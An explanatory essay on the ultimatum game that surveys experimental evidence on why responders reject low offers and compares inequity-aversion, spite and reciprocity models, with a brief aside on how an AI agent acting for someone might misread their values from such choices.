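# Attributing motives to costly human choices, and the risk of misreading values

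## The ultimatum game and the question a rejected offer raises

The ultimatum game is an economics experiment in which two people divide a sum of money. The proposer offers a split. If the responder accepts, each gets the share on offer, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the standard version, the players are anonymous strangers who play once. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported the first experiment with the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). Researchers have since run it in dozens of countries, largely because so many responders turn money down.

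In an ultimatum game over $10, the proposer offers the responder $2 and would keep $8. The responder refuses, so both get nothing. An observer who saw only the refusal would not know why the responder gave up $2.

### What a player who wants only money would do

Economists solve the game by backward induction, working from the last move back to the first. The responder moves last and, if they care only about money, prefers any positive amount to nothing. They therefore accept $2, and would accept one cent. The proposer can predict this, and so offers the smallest amount the rules allow. In Henrich's (2000) version, the players divide $20 in whole dollars, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $19.

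A responder could also threaten to refuse anything below $4. If the proposer believes the threat and offers $4, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out because, if the proposer offered $2 anyway, carrying out the threat would cost the responder $2 and bring in no money.

The money-only prediction therefore assumes that the responder wants only money, that nothing after the game depends on the answer, and that the responder has understood the rules. If the responder refuses, at least one of these assumptions is false, but that does not show that the responder is irrational. In *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) likewise argue that the results contradict the narrow assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but are consistent with rational players who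 also care about other things.

### What people do

In the 1982 experiment, the sums ranged from 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered half and the average offer was 37%. When players returned to the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers. Most of those offers were fairly good, so the 16% figure understates how readily people refuse a bad one. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state in advance the lowest offer they would take than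 when they responded to a specific offer.

For the $10 case, the rejection rate at a given offer is the more useful number. Güth and Kocher summarise the literature as showing that acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. That is too strong for some groups. *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a chapter of CORE Econ's open economics textbook, reports how Kenyan farmers and US university students responded to the same set of possible offers.

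| Share offered to the responder | Kenyan farmers who reject | US students who reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 90% | 35% |
| 30% | 48% | 15% |
| 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the offer is $2 out of $10. Nine in ten of the farmers would refuse it, as would about one in three of the students.

Researchers also ran the same experiment in rural Missouri, where responders refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers did, so the table doesn't show a general difference between Kenyans and Americans. Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences among responders too (lower rejection rates in the western United States than in the eastern, for example), but national scores for individualism, deference to authority and trust did not predict how often people refused. The one Peruvian result in their tabulation, from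 the Machiguenga of the Amazon, combines an average offer of only 26% with a rejection rate of about 5%, so offers that would insult a Kenyan farmer apparently seemed normal there.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran experiments in fifteen small-scale societies and found that people's economic and demographic traits did not explain how they played, within or across groups. In many of the societies, play seemed to follow the patterns of everyday interactions. A person's refusal may therefore reflect what their community considers normal as much as anything particular to that person.

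Some responders in Papua New Guinea even rejected offers of more than half. CORE Econ suggests they may have disliked a very unequal outcome, even one that favoured them, or not wanted the debt that comes with a large gift. Either reason would explain the refusal, but they reflect quite different values.

Offers are no easier to interpret than rejections. Suppose a proposer facing the Kenyan farmers cares only about money. Offering $2 out of $10 has a 10% chance of earning $8, or $0.80 on average. Offering $4 has a 96% chance of earning $6, or $5.76 on average, which beats the certain $5 from an even split. The farmers' most common offer by far was 40%, which could have come from generosity or from a good guess about what responders would accept.

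Two variants of the game help distinguish between such interpretations. In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other cannot reject the division. Researchers use it to see what people give when nothing forces them to. In the impunity game, the responder can reject the offer, but the proposer keeps their share regardless. A responder who rejects $2 loses it, and the proposer still keeps $8.

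The dictator game shows that much of the proposers' apparent generosity is caution. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) describes a comparison by Forsythe and colleagues in which proposers divided $5. In the ultimatum game, 65% of proposers offered half or more, while in the dictator game 21% did and 36% gave nothing.

### Whether the refusals survive real money

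One objection is that $2 is too little to care about. Perhaps people reject it on a whim and would act like the money-only player if more money were at stake.

Responders reject low offers less often when the stakes rise moderately, but they still reject some. Slonim and Roth varied the sum from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages in a Slovak experiment that Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe. Responders rejected 25.6% of offers below half the sum at the lowest stake and 13.6% at the highest.

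Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, went much further. They worked in Indian villages with sums from 20 rupees, about an hour and a half's pay, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' pay. Few proposers make very low offers unprompted, so the instructions explained to them why a responder who wants money should accept any offer. The instructions worked, and 88% of offers were below 30% of the sum. In one arm of the experiment, the rejection rate fell from 46% at the lowest stake to 36%, then 20%, and finally zero at the highest. A blog outline of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports one rejection in 24 at the highest stake.

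The second-highest stake, 2,000 rupees, is to my mind the telling one.

A fifth of that sum was worth about 32 hours of work, and one in five responders in the same arm still rejected the offer they received.

Some responders will therefore give up days of pay to refuse an offer, whatever their motive, but nearly everyone has a limit. Karagözoğlu and Urhan distinguish two kinds of theory that could explain this result, since both predict that refusals decline as the stakes rise. In one, people choose less fairness when it costs them more money, and in the other, they make fewer mistakes when more money depends on their answer.

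### Motive, value, emotion and mistake

Four words need keeping apart before anyone can say what the refused $2 means.

A motive is what moved a person to make a particular choice, while a value is something the person cares about across situations and would stand by on reflection. People often act on motives that don't match their values. Someone may refuse $2 to get back at a rude proposer, then think it over the next day and not want to be a person who pays to get back at people. Someone else, though, may refuse for the same reason and defend the choice for years because they believe in not letting bad treatment pass.

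A passing emotion is a feeling that an event sets off and that fades with time. It can motivate a choice without reflecting any lasting value, though it can also be a sign of one, since people tend to get angry about things that matter to them. A choice is a mistake when it does not serve what the person wanted even at the time, because they misread the rules, misheard the offer or thought a better one would follow.

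Mistakes cannot explain the general pattern of refusals. Güth and Kocher consider the best version of that idea, in which people make mistakes more often when those mistakes lose them less money. This would explain why responders refuse small offers more than large ones, but not why they refuse substantial unfair offers so often. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found no systematic link between responders' experience with the game and their rejection rate, although confusion should fade with practice. Even so, any single refusal could be a mistake, and the responder who turned down $2 may have thought there was a second round.

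### What a costly choice reveals

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose, an approach that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If a person could have had either A or B and took A, the observer infers that they prefer A to B, or at least do not prefer B. The approach is attractive because it doesn't require trusting what people say about themselves.

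We learn more from costly choices than from cheap ones. Let v be the dollar value to the responder of everything that refusing brings. If a responder who understands the game refuses $2, v must be at least 2. If the offer had been one cent, the same refusal would show only that v is at least 0.01, and boredom could be enough to explain it.

But v is a total that may include relief at avoiding a lopsided outcome, satisfaction at hitting back, the release of anger and the expected benefit of a reputation for toughness. The refusal shows only that these add up to $2 or more, which is one inequality with four unknowns. Raising the offer until the responder accepts would give a closer estimate of the total, but it would not reveal how much each part contributes.

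The inference also depends on the choice set, meaning the options the person had or believed they had. Our responder could not ask for $5, complain, or take the $2 and record an objection. The responder might have much preferred an even split, so choosing nothing for both over $2 and $8 does not show that they wanted the proposer to have nothing.

Beliefs about the options matter just as much. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report a study by Straub and Murnighan in which 29 of 45 people would accept one cent when they did not know how much the proposer was dividing, but only 11 would when they knew the sum and could see how much the proposer was keeping.

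The main explanations of the refused $2 are these:

- Preferences about the division: the responder dislikes unequal outcomes (inequity aversion), or counts the proposer's gain as a loss (spite).
- Negative reciprocity: the responder pays to hurt a proposer who acted unkindly.
- Anger: the offer provokes a feeling, and the feeling drives the refusal.
- Reputation concern: the responder wants to be known, now or later, as someone who does not accept bad treatment.

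They can be true together, and of different people in the same experiment.

### The same question outside the laboratory

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $1,000 deposit and offers $400 to settle. The tenant refuses and sues, even though the case will cost more in lost working time than it can recover. The tenant may find the split intolerable, want to answer the landlord's contempt, or still be furious. The tenant may also be overestimating the odds in court, in which case the refusal was an attempt to get more money and is weak evidence of a concern for fairness.

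CORE Econ suggests viewing a strike over pay as another ultimatum game, in which the employer's final offer is the proposal and the strike is the rejection. Workers sometimes stay out until they have lost more in wages than the raise would return within the year. But unlike two strangers in a laboratory, they will bargain with the same employer again, and a strike that loses them money this year may earn it back in the next round. An observer who counts only this year's wages will overstate what the workers gave up, and may mistake a bargaining plan for a stand on principle.

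An AI system that acts for people has to settle on some explanation of their choices. Suppose the responder has an AI agent handle future bargaining, and the agent's only evidence is the refused $2. If the responder dislikes unequal outcomes, the agent should turn down an $8–$2 split even when a coin toss produced it. If the responder was reacting to unkindness, the agent should accept the $2 from the coin toss, since nobody was unkind. If the responder refused out of anger, the agent might do best to wait a day and ask. If the responder was protecting a reputation, the agent should refuse such offers only when others will hear of it.

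The same difficulty arises for a system that learns what people want from records of their choices. If it interprets the refusal as spite, it will infer that this person wants others to have less, and it may act on that inference even when nobody has treated the person badly.

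## Fairness and spite as preferences about the division

The simplest explanation for refusing the $2 is that the responder cares about the division itself. They would rather both players get nothing than get $2 themselves while the proposer gets $8. In this explanation, their choice doesn't depend on who chose the split, what the proposer meant by it, or who will hear of their answer.

That description fits someone who dislikes inequality as well as someone who resents the proposer's gain. The first person would feel some discomfort at holding the $8, while the second would enjoy having it. Economists have precise models of both preferences.

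### Inequity aversion

The best-known model of inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For a person who receives x while the other player receives y, it gives the person's utility as

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the person's own money. When the other player has more, the second term subtracts α times the gap between them, so α measures how much the person minds being behind. The β term does the same when the person is ahead. At an even split, both gaps are zero and only the money counts. In larger groups, the person compares themselves with each of the others and averages the gaps.

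Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), and that β lies between 0 and 1. They find a β of 1 implausible because someone with that value would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead. They set no upper limit on α.

In the $10 case, accepting gives the responder 2 − 6α, because the proposer would be $6 ahead. Refusing gives zero, because both players get nothing. The responder therefore refuses if 2 − 6α is below zero, which means if α is above 1/3. Someone with an α of exactly 1/3 would be just willing to pay $1 to take $4 from a richer person, which is the same ratio as giving up $2 to destroy the proposer's $8.

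The same steps work for any offer. Call the responder's share of the sum s, so that the proposer keeps 1 − s and leads by 1 − 2s. The responder refuses when s − α(1 − 2s) is below zero, or

s < α / (1 + 2α)

An α of 1/3 gives a threshold of 20%, and an α of 1 gives 33%. The threshold rises with α but never reaches one half, and a responder with β below 1 accepts every offer of half or more.

Some behaviour falls outside the model. The people in Papua New Guinea who turned down more than half would need a very large β, since refusing 60% of the sum takes a β above 3. In the model, the threshold for refusal is also the same share of the sum at every stake, because multiplying all the sums by a thousand multiplies both the money and the gap by a thousand. In the Indian villages, though, refusals nearly vanished at the highest stake. Fehr and Schmidt used linear functions for simplicity, and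 these are at best a fair approximation over modest sums.

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed a similar model, in which people care about their own money and their own share of the total. For a given amount of money, they like an equal share best. When everybody gets nothing, the shares count as equal. Refusing $2 therefore raises the responder's share from 20% to 50%, at a cost of $2.

With two players the models mostly agree, but in larger groups they can differ. Suppose someone has $2 out of a total of $12. In the Bolton–Ockenfels model, they don't care whether two others hold $5 each or one holds $10 and the other nothing. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, they dislike the second division more. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people do make such comparisons, since those who contribute to a common project punish the member who contributed nothing, but not each other. They also object that Bolton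 and Ockenfels assume tiny departures from equality don't bother people. A dictator who wants more money would then never give away exactly half, yet about 40% did in an experiment by Andreoni and Miller.

### Why the explanation is attractive

The best argument for inequity aversion is the range of behavior it explains. People give money away in dictator games and destroy it in ultimatum games by refusing offers. Neither simple altruism nor simple spite explains both, as Fehr and Charness (2024) point out in *Social Preferences*. An inequity-averse person does both because they want the other player to have more when they are ahead and less when they are behind.

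The model also explains why fair-minded people sometimes accept very low offers. Suppose two responders face the same $2 offer, and a random draw decides who gets it if both accept. If one refuses and the other accepts, the proposer still keeps $8 and the other responder gets the $2. The one who refuses loses a chance at $2 without preventing the unequal split, so even a strongly inequity-averse person accepts. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which five responders competed in this way. By the last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. This shows that people can refuse a low offer in one setting and accept it in another without any change in what they care about. It is weaker evidence that they value equality, because spiteful people and people who want only money would also accept.

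Outside bargaining, Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman had people rank outcomes for themselves and another person. With their own income fixed, people ranked equal outcomes well above those in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, though less strongly. In the ultimatum game, some responders reject lopsided splits even when a random device produces them. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, doubled the starting allocation of the trusting player in a trust game, where one player decides whether to rely on another to share. The frequency of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as one would expect if people mind giving to someone who is already better off.

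### Spite explains the same refusals

The simplest model of spite takes the person's own money and subtracts a fraction of the other player's, whoever is ahead:

U = x − σ · y

Accepting the $2 would now give 2 − 8σ and refusing would give zero, so the responder refuses if σ is above 1/4. In general, the responder refuses when the offered share s is below σ/(1 + σ).

Suppose an observer sees a responder answer every possible offer and refuse anything below a share t, where t is less than one half. Both models fit that record exactly, the inequity-aversion model with α = t/(1 − 2t) and the spite model with σ = t/(1 − t). A responder who refuses anything below 40%, for example, has either an α of 2 or a σ of 2/3.

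The table lists the four values of α that Fehr and Schmidt chose to match earlier ultimatum results, and the σ that would produce the same behaviour as each.

| α (dislike of being behind) | σ (spite) | Refuses offers below | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 44% | 10% |

On these figures, 70% of responders would refuse $2 out of $10, which is between the rates for Kenyan farmers (90%) and American students (35%). The fit would be equally good if all of those responders were spiteful.

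When the other player has more, the Fehr–Schmidt utility is (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing by 1 + α leaves x − [α/(1 + α)]y, which is the spite model with σ = α/(1 + α). Dividing a utility by a positive number changes no choice, so the two people rank all outcomes in which they do not come out ahead in the same order. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) treats spite and aversion to being behind as equivalent. More offers, larger sums or a hundred repetitions would not distinguish the two people. The impunity game would not distinguish them either, because both would take the $2 when refusing it leaves the proposer's $8 untouched.

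The only difference is in β. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, a person with a σ of 1/4 has an α of 1/3 and a β of −1/3, which means they enjoy being ahead as much as they dislike being behind. Fehr and Schmidt leave negative values of β out of their main model, although they say such people clearly exist. They can do this because a responder's answers to low offers depend only on α, but this also means that someone trying to learn the responder's values can't infer β from those answers.

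### Where the two part

Suppose the responder is instead the dictator, with $10 to divide. Giving away $1 costs them $1 and narrows their lead by $2. This is worth it if 2β is more than 1, so an inequity-averse person with β above 1/2 gives until the split is even. A spiteful person gives nothing, however small their σ, because they would lose the dollar and also resent the other's gain.

A gift is good evidence against spite. Keeping the whole $10 is poor evidence of spite, because inequity-averse people with β below 1/2 and people who want only money also keep it all. In the $5 dictator game of Forsythe and colleagues, 43% of dictators gave something but less than half, whereas the linear model allows only giving nothing or splitting evenly. Fehr and Schmidt allow for these intermediate gifts by letting each extra dollar of advantage bother people more than the last.

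A better test fixes the person's own payment at $10 and lets them choose whether someone else gets $5 or $8, so kindness costs them nothing. Anyone with a β above zero picks $8, and anyone with a σ above zero picks $5.

Kerschbamer (2015) developed a systematic test along these lines. It offers people a series of choices between an equal split and an unequal one, sometimes with themselves ahead and sometimes behind, at varying cost. In the results collected by Fehr and Charness, the test classified 65% of Germans, 42% of Americans and 23% of Danes in broad population samples as inequity-averse, and 14%, 8% and 9% as spiteful. Student samples from Austria, Germany and Poland contained far fewer inequity-averse people (7% to 12%), and in the Polish sample spiteful people were almost as common.

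Based on these shares, an observer who attributed an unknown American's refusal to inequity aversion would be wrong about one time in six, if spite were the only other possible motive. For a Dane, the observer would be wrong more than one time in four. These figures are rough, because the shares include people whose preferences are too weak to make them refuse $2. Inequity aversion is still the better first guess about an adult stranger, but spite is too common for an observer to rely on that guess alone.

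### Does the same person behave the same way elsewhere?

If α and β describe something stable about a person, measuring them in one game should help predict what that person does in another. Fehr and Schmidt suggested this test themselves. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran it at Royal Holloway, University of London, for *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2010), and 61 of the participants gave answers consistent enough to analyse.

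Each student played four games over sums of about £20 and did not learn the others' choices until the end. Blanco and colleagues calculated α from the offers a student would refuse in an ultimatum game. For β, they asked students to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and an equal payment to both, which rose from zero to £20 each. For example, a student who switched to the equal payment at £8 each gave up £12 for equality, and so had a β of about 0.6.

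The spread of α across the group closely matched the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. Within individuals, however, α and β were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 students minded being ahead more than being behind. The algebra shows that refusals need not reveal β directly. Because α and β were unrelated in this group, Blanco and colleagues also could not use a student's refusals as indirect evidence of whether that student would pay for equality when ahead.

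Predictions for the other choices were mostly poor. In the public good game, each of two players decided how much of £10 to put into a common pot, which paid each player 70p for every pound in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player chose whether to cooperate, and the other then chose how to respond.

| Choice | Who should make it | How many of them did | How many of the rest did |
|---|---|---|---|
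| Offer half as proposer | β above 0.5 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Put nothing in the pot | β below 0.3 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first | α below 0.52 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the other cooperates | β below 0.3 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

Only the last row shows much of a difference, and even that is borderline by the usual statistical standard. Yet the group totals were often close to the model's predictions. The model predicted at least 33 even offers and there were 29, and it predicted 20 contributions of zero and there were 17. But the people who made these choices were largely not the ones it had predicted. So a model can describe a population quite well and still be a bad guide to the individual who turned down $2.

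Some later evidence is more favourable to explanations based on preferences about the division. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (2019), found that these preferences had significant explanatory power for behaviour in a public good game and a trust game in a large and varied Danish sample.

A good deal of evidence also suggests that people are inequity-averse on average. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. The estimates varied widely, with 57 of the 145 values of α zero or negative, and α and β were again essentially uncorrelated.

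Much of the variation depends on how researchers measure α. Using an updated version of the meta-analysis, Fehr and Charness report a mean α of 0.727 in strategic games, where each player's earnings depend on what the other does, and 0.266 in dictator games. By the threshold formula, someone with the higher α would refuse anything below about $3 out of $10, while someone with the lower α would refuse only offers below about $1.74 and so would take the $2.

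Student samples show the same gap. About 69% of the Royal Holloway students had an α of at least 0.4, high enough to refuse a fifth of the sum. In the student samples that took Kerschbamer's test, which involves no bargaining, only 11% to 22% were classed as inequity-averse or spiteful. Charness and Rabin found something similar when they had students choose whether another person would get 400 or 750, with the students getting 400 either way. 69% chose 750, although equal payments would have cost them nothing.

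Defenders of the model can reply that Blanco and colleagues measured β in the wrong kind of game. Fehr and Schmidt said from the start that α could reflect a direct concern for equality or stand in for a reaction to the intentions behind an unequal offer. They later argued that researchers should estimate the parameters in strategic situations, where such reactions can occur. Blanco and colleagues agree that this explains a good part of their results. A student's response to a partner's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a strategic choice, correlated with that student's ultimatum offers (0.49) and contributions to the pot (0.41). But the researchers had measured α in a strategic game, and it still failed to predict who would contribute or cooperate first.

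The reply also changes what α means. If α partly reflects a reaction to how the proposer behaved, it is no longer purely a preference about the division, and it should be smaller when a coin toss, rather than a proposer, determines the split.

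## Negative reciprocity as an answer to unkind intent

People refuse unequal splits less often when chance, rather than a proposer, sets them. Negative reciprocity would explain this, because a responder who would give up $2 to punish a proposer for not offering $5 has no reason to punish anyone when nobody chose the offer.

Most people already judge harm by the intent behind it. Gigerenzer and McElreath (2003), in *Social Intelligence in Games*, point out that children of about five or six distinguish deliberate harm from accidental or unavoidable harm, and that courts do the same. They wonder why economists needed an experiment to find out whether intentions matter. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, add an example from politics and business, where leaders who impose losses often insist that there is no alternative. Leaders who are believed are harder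 to blame and face less opposition. Preferences about who gets how much can't explain this on their own, because the losses are the same whether or not people believe the leaders.

### Turning unkindness into a prediction

Rabin (1993) proposed the first formal model of this motive, for games in which two players move simultaneously. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended it to games in which players take turns, such as the ultimatum game. In both models, the responder compares an offer with the midpoint between the most and the least the proposer could have given them. If the proposer can offer anything from $0 to $10, the midpoint is $5, and an offer of $2 is unkind by $3. If the proposer can offer only $2, the midpoint is also $2, so the offer is neither kind nor unkind and the responder has no reason to refuse it.

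Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine intentions with a concern for the outcome. In their model, the kindness of an offer is

kindness = ϑ × (responder's money − proposer's money)

The difference in brackets is the outcome term, which is negative when the proposer would end up with more. The intention factor ϑ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the proposer is responsible for that outcome. The responder's utility is then

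U = responder's money + ρ × kindness × change in the proposer's money

where ρ is the strength of the person's concern for reciprocity, and the change is relative to what the proposer expected to get. Hurting an unkind proposer raises the responder's utility, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

Three rules determine the intention factor for a low offer:

- If the proposer could have offered more without ending up behind the responder, ϑ is 1.
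- If the proposer could not have offered more, ϑ falls to a personal value, ε, which measures how much the responder minds an unequal outcome that nobody intended.
- If every better offer would have put the proposer behind, ϑ is lower the further behind they would have been, but never lower than ε.

In the $10 case, the outcome term is 2 − 8 = −6. The proposer could have offered $5, so ϑ is 1 and the kindness is −6. Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept. Accepting then changes nothing for the proposer and gives the responder a utility of 2. Refusing costs the proposer $8 and gives the responder a utility of ρ × (−6) × (−8), or 48ρ, so the responder refuses if ρ is above 1/24. If the proposer had no other option, refusing gives the responder only 48ρε, so ρ must be above 1/(24ε). A responder with an ε of zero always takes the $2 in that case. With an ε of 1, the responder reacts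 only to the outcome, much as an inequity-averse person does.

The full model also includes the proposer's expectations. A proposer who already expects a refusal loses little when it comes, which weakens the responder's motive for refusing. In equilibrium, everyone's expectations are correct, and the responder accepts with probability 1/(24ρϑ), or always if that figure is above 1. If ρ and ε are both 0.2, as in Falk and Fischbacher's illustration, the responder accepts a deliberate offer of $2 about 21% of the time and always accepts an unavoidable one.

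If ρ is fixed, the formula implies that people will refuse more readily as the stakes rise, but in the Indian villages they refused less. When the players divide $1,000 instead of $10, the responder's share rises 100-fold, from $2 to $200, but the 48 in the calculation rises 10,000-fold, to 480,000. Falk and Fischbacher set the sum to 1, which removes the problem only if ρ can vary with the stakes.

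### What people count as unkind

Falk and Fischbacher based the intention factor on a questionnaire. They asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone was splitting 10 Swiss francs, then worth about $7, with them. The students rated each possible offer from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). When the other person could choose any split in whole francs, an offer of 4 francs scored −23 and an even split scored +29.

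The students then rated the same offers again with fewer options available. The table shows how this affected their view of a 2-franc offer.

| What the other person could have offered | Average rating of an offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 10 | −72 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | −71 |
| 2 or 8 | −48 |
| 2 only | −32 |
| 2, 1 or 0 | −9 |

The students would have received the same 2 francs each time, and the other person the same 8. Their reactions depended on whether an even split was available, since removing most of the other options made almost no difference as long as the even split remained. When the other person's only alternative was to give away 8 francs, the students were more forgiving, apparently because they didn't expect anyone to choose the smaller share.

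The rating of −32 is a problem for a theory based on intentions alone, because someone with no choice cannot have meant anything by the offer. That rating is 44% of the rating for a free choice, which suggests an average ε of about 0.44. A responder with that ε would need a concern for reciprocity more than twice as strong to refuse an unavoidable $2 offer as to refuse a deliberate one.

The ratings also vary more than the model allows. In its full version, the intention factor is ε in each of the last three rows, so the ratings should be equal, but they range from −48 to −9. The students judged someone who had made the best of three poor options much less harshly than someone who had no choice. But they were only rating imaginary offers, and calling an offer unkind cost them no money.

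### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested the idea with mini-ultimatum games, in which refusing did cost something. The proposer chose between two fixed splits, and the responder accepted or refused the chosen one. One option always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder (8/2). The other was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or a second 8/2, and in that last case the proposer had no real choice.

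In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012) report that responders refused the 8/2 offer 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and 27% of the time when the alternative was 2/8. Responders refused least often when the alternative was 10/0 or when the proposer had no alternative.

A theory based only on outcomes cannot explain this pattern. An inequity-averse responder rejects 8/2 if their α is above 1/3, whatever split the proposer passed over, and the alternative makes no difference to a spiteful responder either. Each responder should therefore give the same answer in all four games, making the four rejection rates equal. Letting α vary between games could fit the observed rates, with 44% of people above 1/3 in one game and 27% in another. But α would then describe how people react to the proposer's choice, which is what the reciprocity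 models are meant to explain.

*Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tested the reciprocity models against each other with twelve mini-ultimatum games. In an online experiment, 427 students at the University of Hamburg said whether they would accept each possible offer. Each offer divided at most 10 talers, worth €2 each. Only one pair in ten was paid, and for only one game. Every game included an 8/2 split.

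| Other splits the proposer could have offered | Refused 8/2 | Intention factor (Falk–Fischbacher) | Kindness relative to the midpoint (Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | ε | 0 |
| 9/1 | 32% | ε | +0.5 |
| 3/7 | 48% | 1/3, or ε if higher | −2.5 |
| 3/4 | 49% | 5/6, or ε if higher | −1 |
| 4/3 | 54% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7/3 | 55% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 5/5 | 57% | 1 | −1.5 |
| 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 48% | 1 | 0 |
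| 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | 59% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | 61% | 1 | −1 |
| 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | 62% | 1 | −1.5 |

The midpoint model predicts refusals poorly. It predicts the most refusals when the alternative was 3/7, since the responder then missed out on the largest gain, but that game ranked in the lower half for refusals. It also predicts no refusals when the kindness is zero or positive. Yet about a third of responders refused when the proposer had no choice, and nearly as many refused when the proposer had picked the offer that was better for them. A responder who cares only about intentions would have accepted in both games.

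Theories based only on intentions also have difficulty explaining gifts in the dictator game, because the recipient has done nothing that a dictator could repay. In the Falk–Fischbacher model, a dictator with an ε of zero gives nothing, so gifts require some concern for the outcome.

The intention factor works well in the first seven games, where the proposer had at most one alternative. About a third of responders refused when the factor was at its minimum, about half when it was intermediate, and slightly more when it was 1. Individuals were also fairly consistent. Of the 235 people who refused 8/2 when the alternative was 7/3, 203 also refused it when the alternative was 4/3. The model wrongly predicted a difference between 3/7 and 3/4, which produced almost identical results.

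It fails in the last five games, where the proposer had four options. The factor is 1 in all of them, because a single reasonable alternative is enough to make a low offer fully intentional. Refusals should therefore have been equally common across the five games, but the rates clustered around 50% and 60%. Adding 10/0 and 9/1 to the choice between 8/2 and 5/5 reduced refusals from 57% to 50%, although the proposer could still have offered half.

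In the two games with fewer refusals, 8/2 was the second-best of the four offers for the responder. In the other three, it was the worst or second-worst. People seem to judge an offer by its place among all the options, not just by whether a fair one was available. Hinz and Nicklisch suggest comparing an offer with the median offer instead of a single alternative. They thought of this after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new games.

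### When nobody chose the offer

Changing the proposer's alternatives changes both what the responder missed out on and what the proposer could have intended. Someone who refuses an 8/2 split when 5/5 was also possible may be thinking less about the proposer's motives than about the extra 3 they could have had. Taking the choice away from the proposer helps separate these explanations.

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) asked responders for the lowest amount they would accept from the other player, a neutral third party or a random device. Their answers determined the other player's earnings in every case. Radke and colleagues report that responders accepted lower amounts from the random device than from the other player. Some people still refused extremely poor random offers. Falk and Fischbacher explain these refusals in their model by an ε between 0 and 1.

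Falk and colleagues (2008) criticise two features of Blount's design. When offers came from people, participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning their role, so they had already put themselves in the proposer's place. They had not done so when offers came from the random device. In one version of the experiment, the proposers did not exist, and some participants may have guessed this.

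Falk and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a different game. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could give the second up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 away. The second could then reward the first or spend points to punish them. Each point spent on punishment took 3 points from the first player. In one version, the first player chose freely. In the other, an experimenter rolled dice in front of the second player to determine the first player's move. The dice followed the pattern of choices people had made in an earlier experiment, so nobody could object that the dice were unfair.

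Both rewards and punishments were much weaker with the dice, but on average they did not disappear. With the dice, 30% of second players neither rewarded nor punished, compared with none when the first player had chosen. When first players chose for themselves, 40% of second players both rewarded kindness and punished unkindness, 21% only rewarded and 15% only punished. An observer who sees someone pay to punish bad treatment therefore can't assume that they would also pay to return a favour.

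Many other studies have had people play against a computer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* (2024) notes that responders refuse significantly less often when they believe the proposer is a computer. Radke and colleagues explain that this is a poor test of intentions because reciprocity and inequity aversion both predict fewer refusals. When a computer is the proposer, no person treats the responder unkindly, and no person receives the $8 and ends up ahead of the responder.

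In their own experiment, fifty participants responded to 8/2 offers. The alternatives to 8/2 were the same four that Falk and colleagues had used in 2003. In half of the rounds, participants believed another person had chosen the offer. In the rest, they believed a computer had picked it at random on that person's behalf, and that the person would still receive the money.

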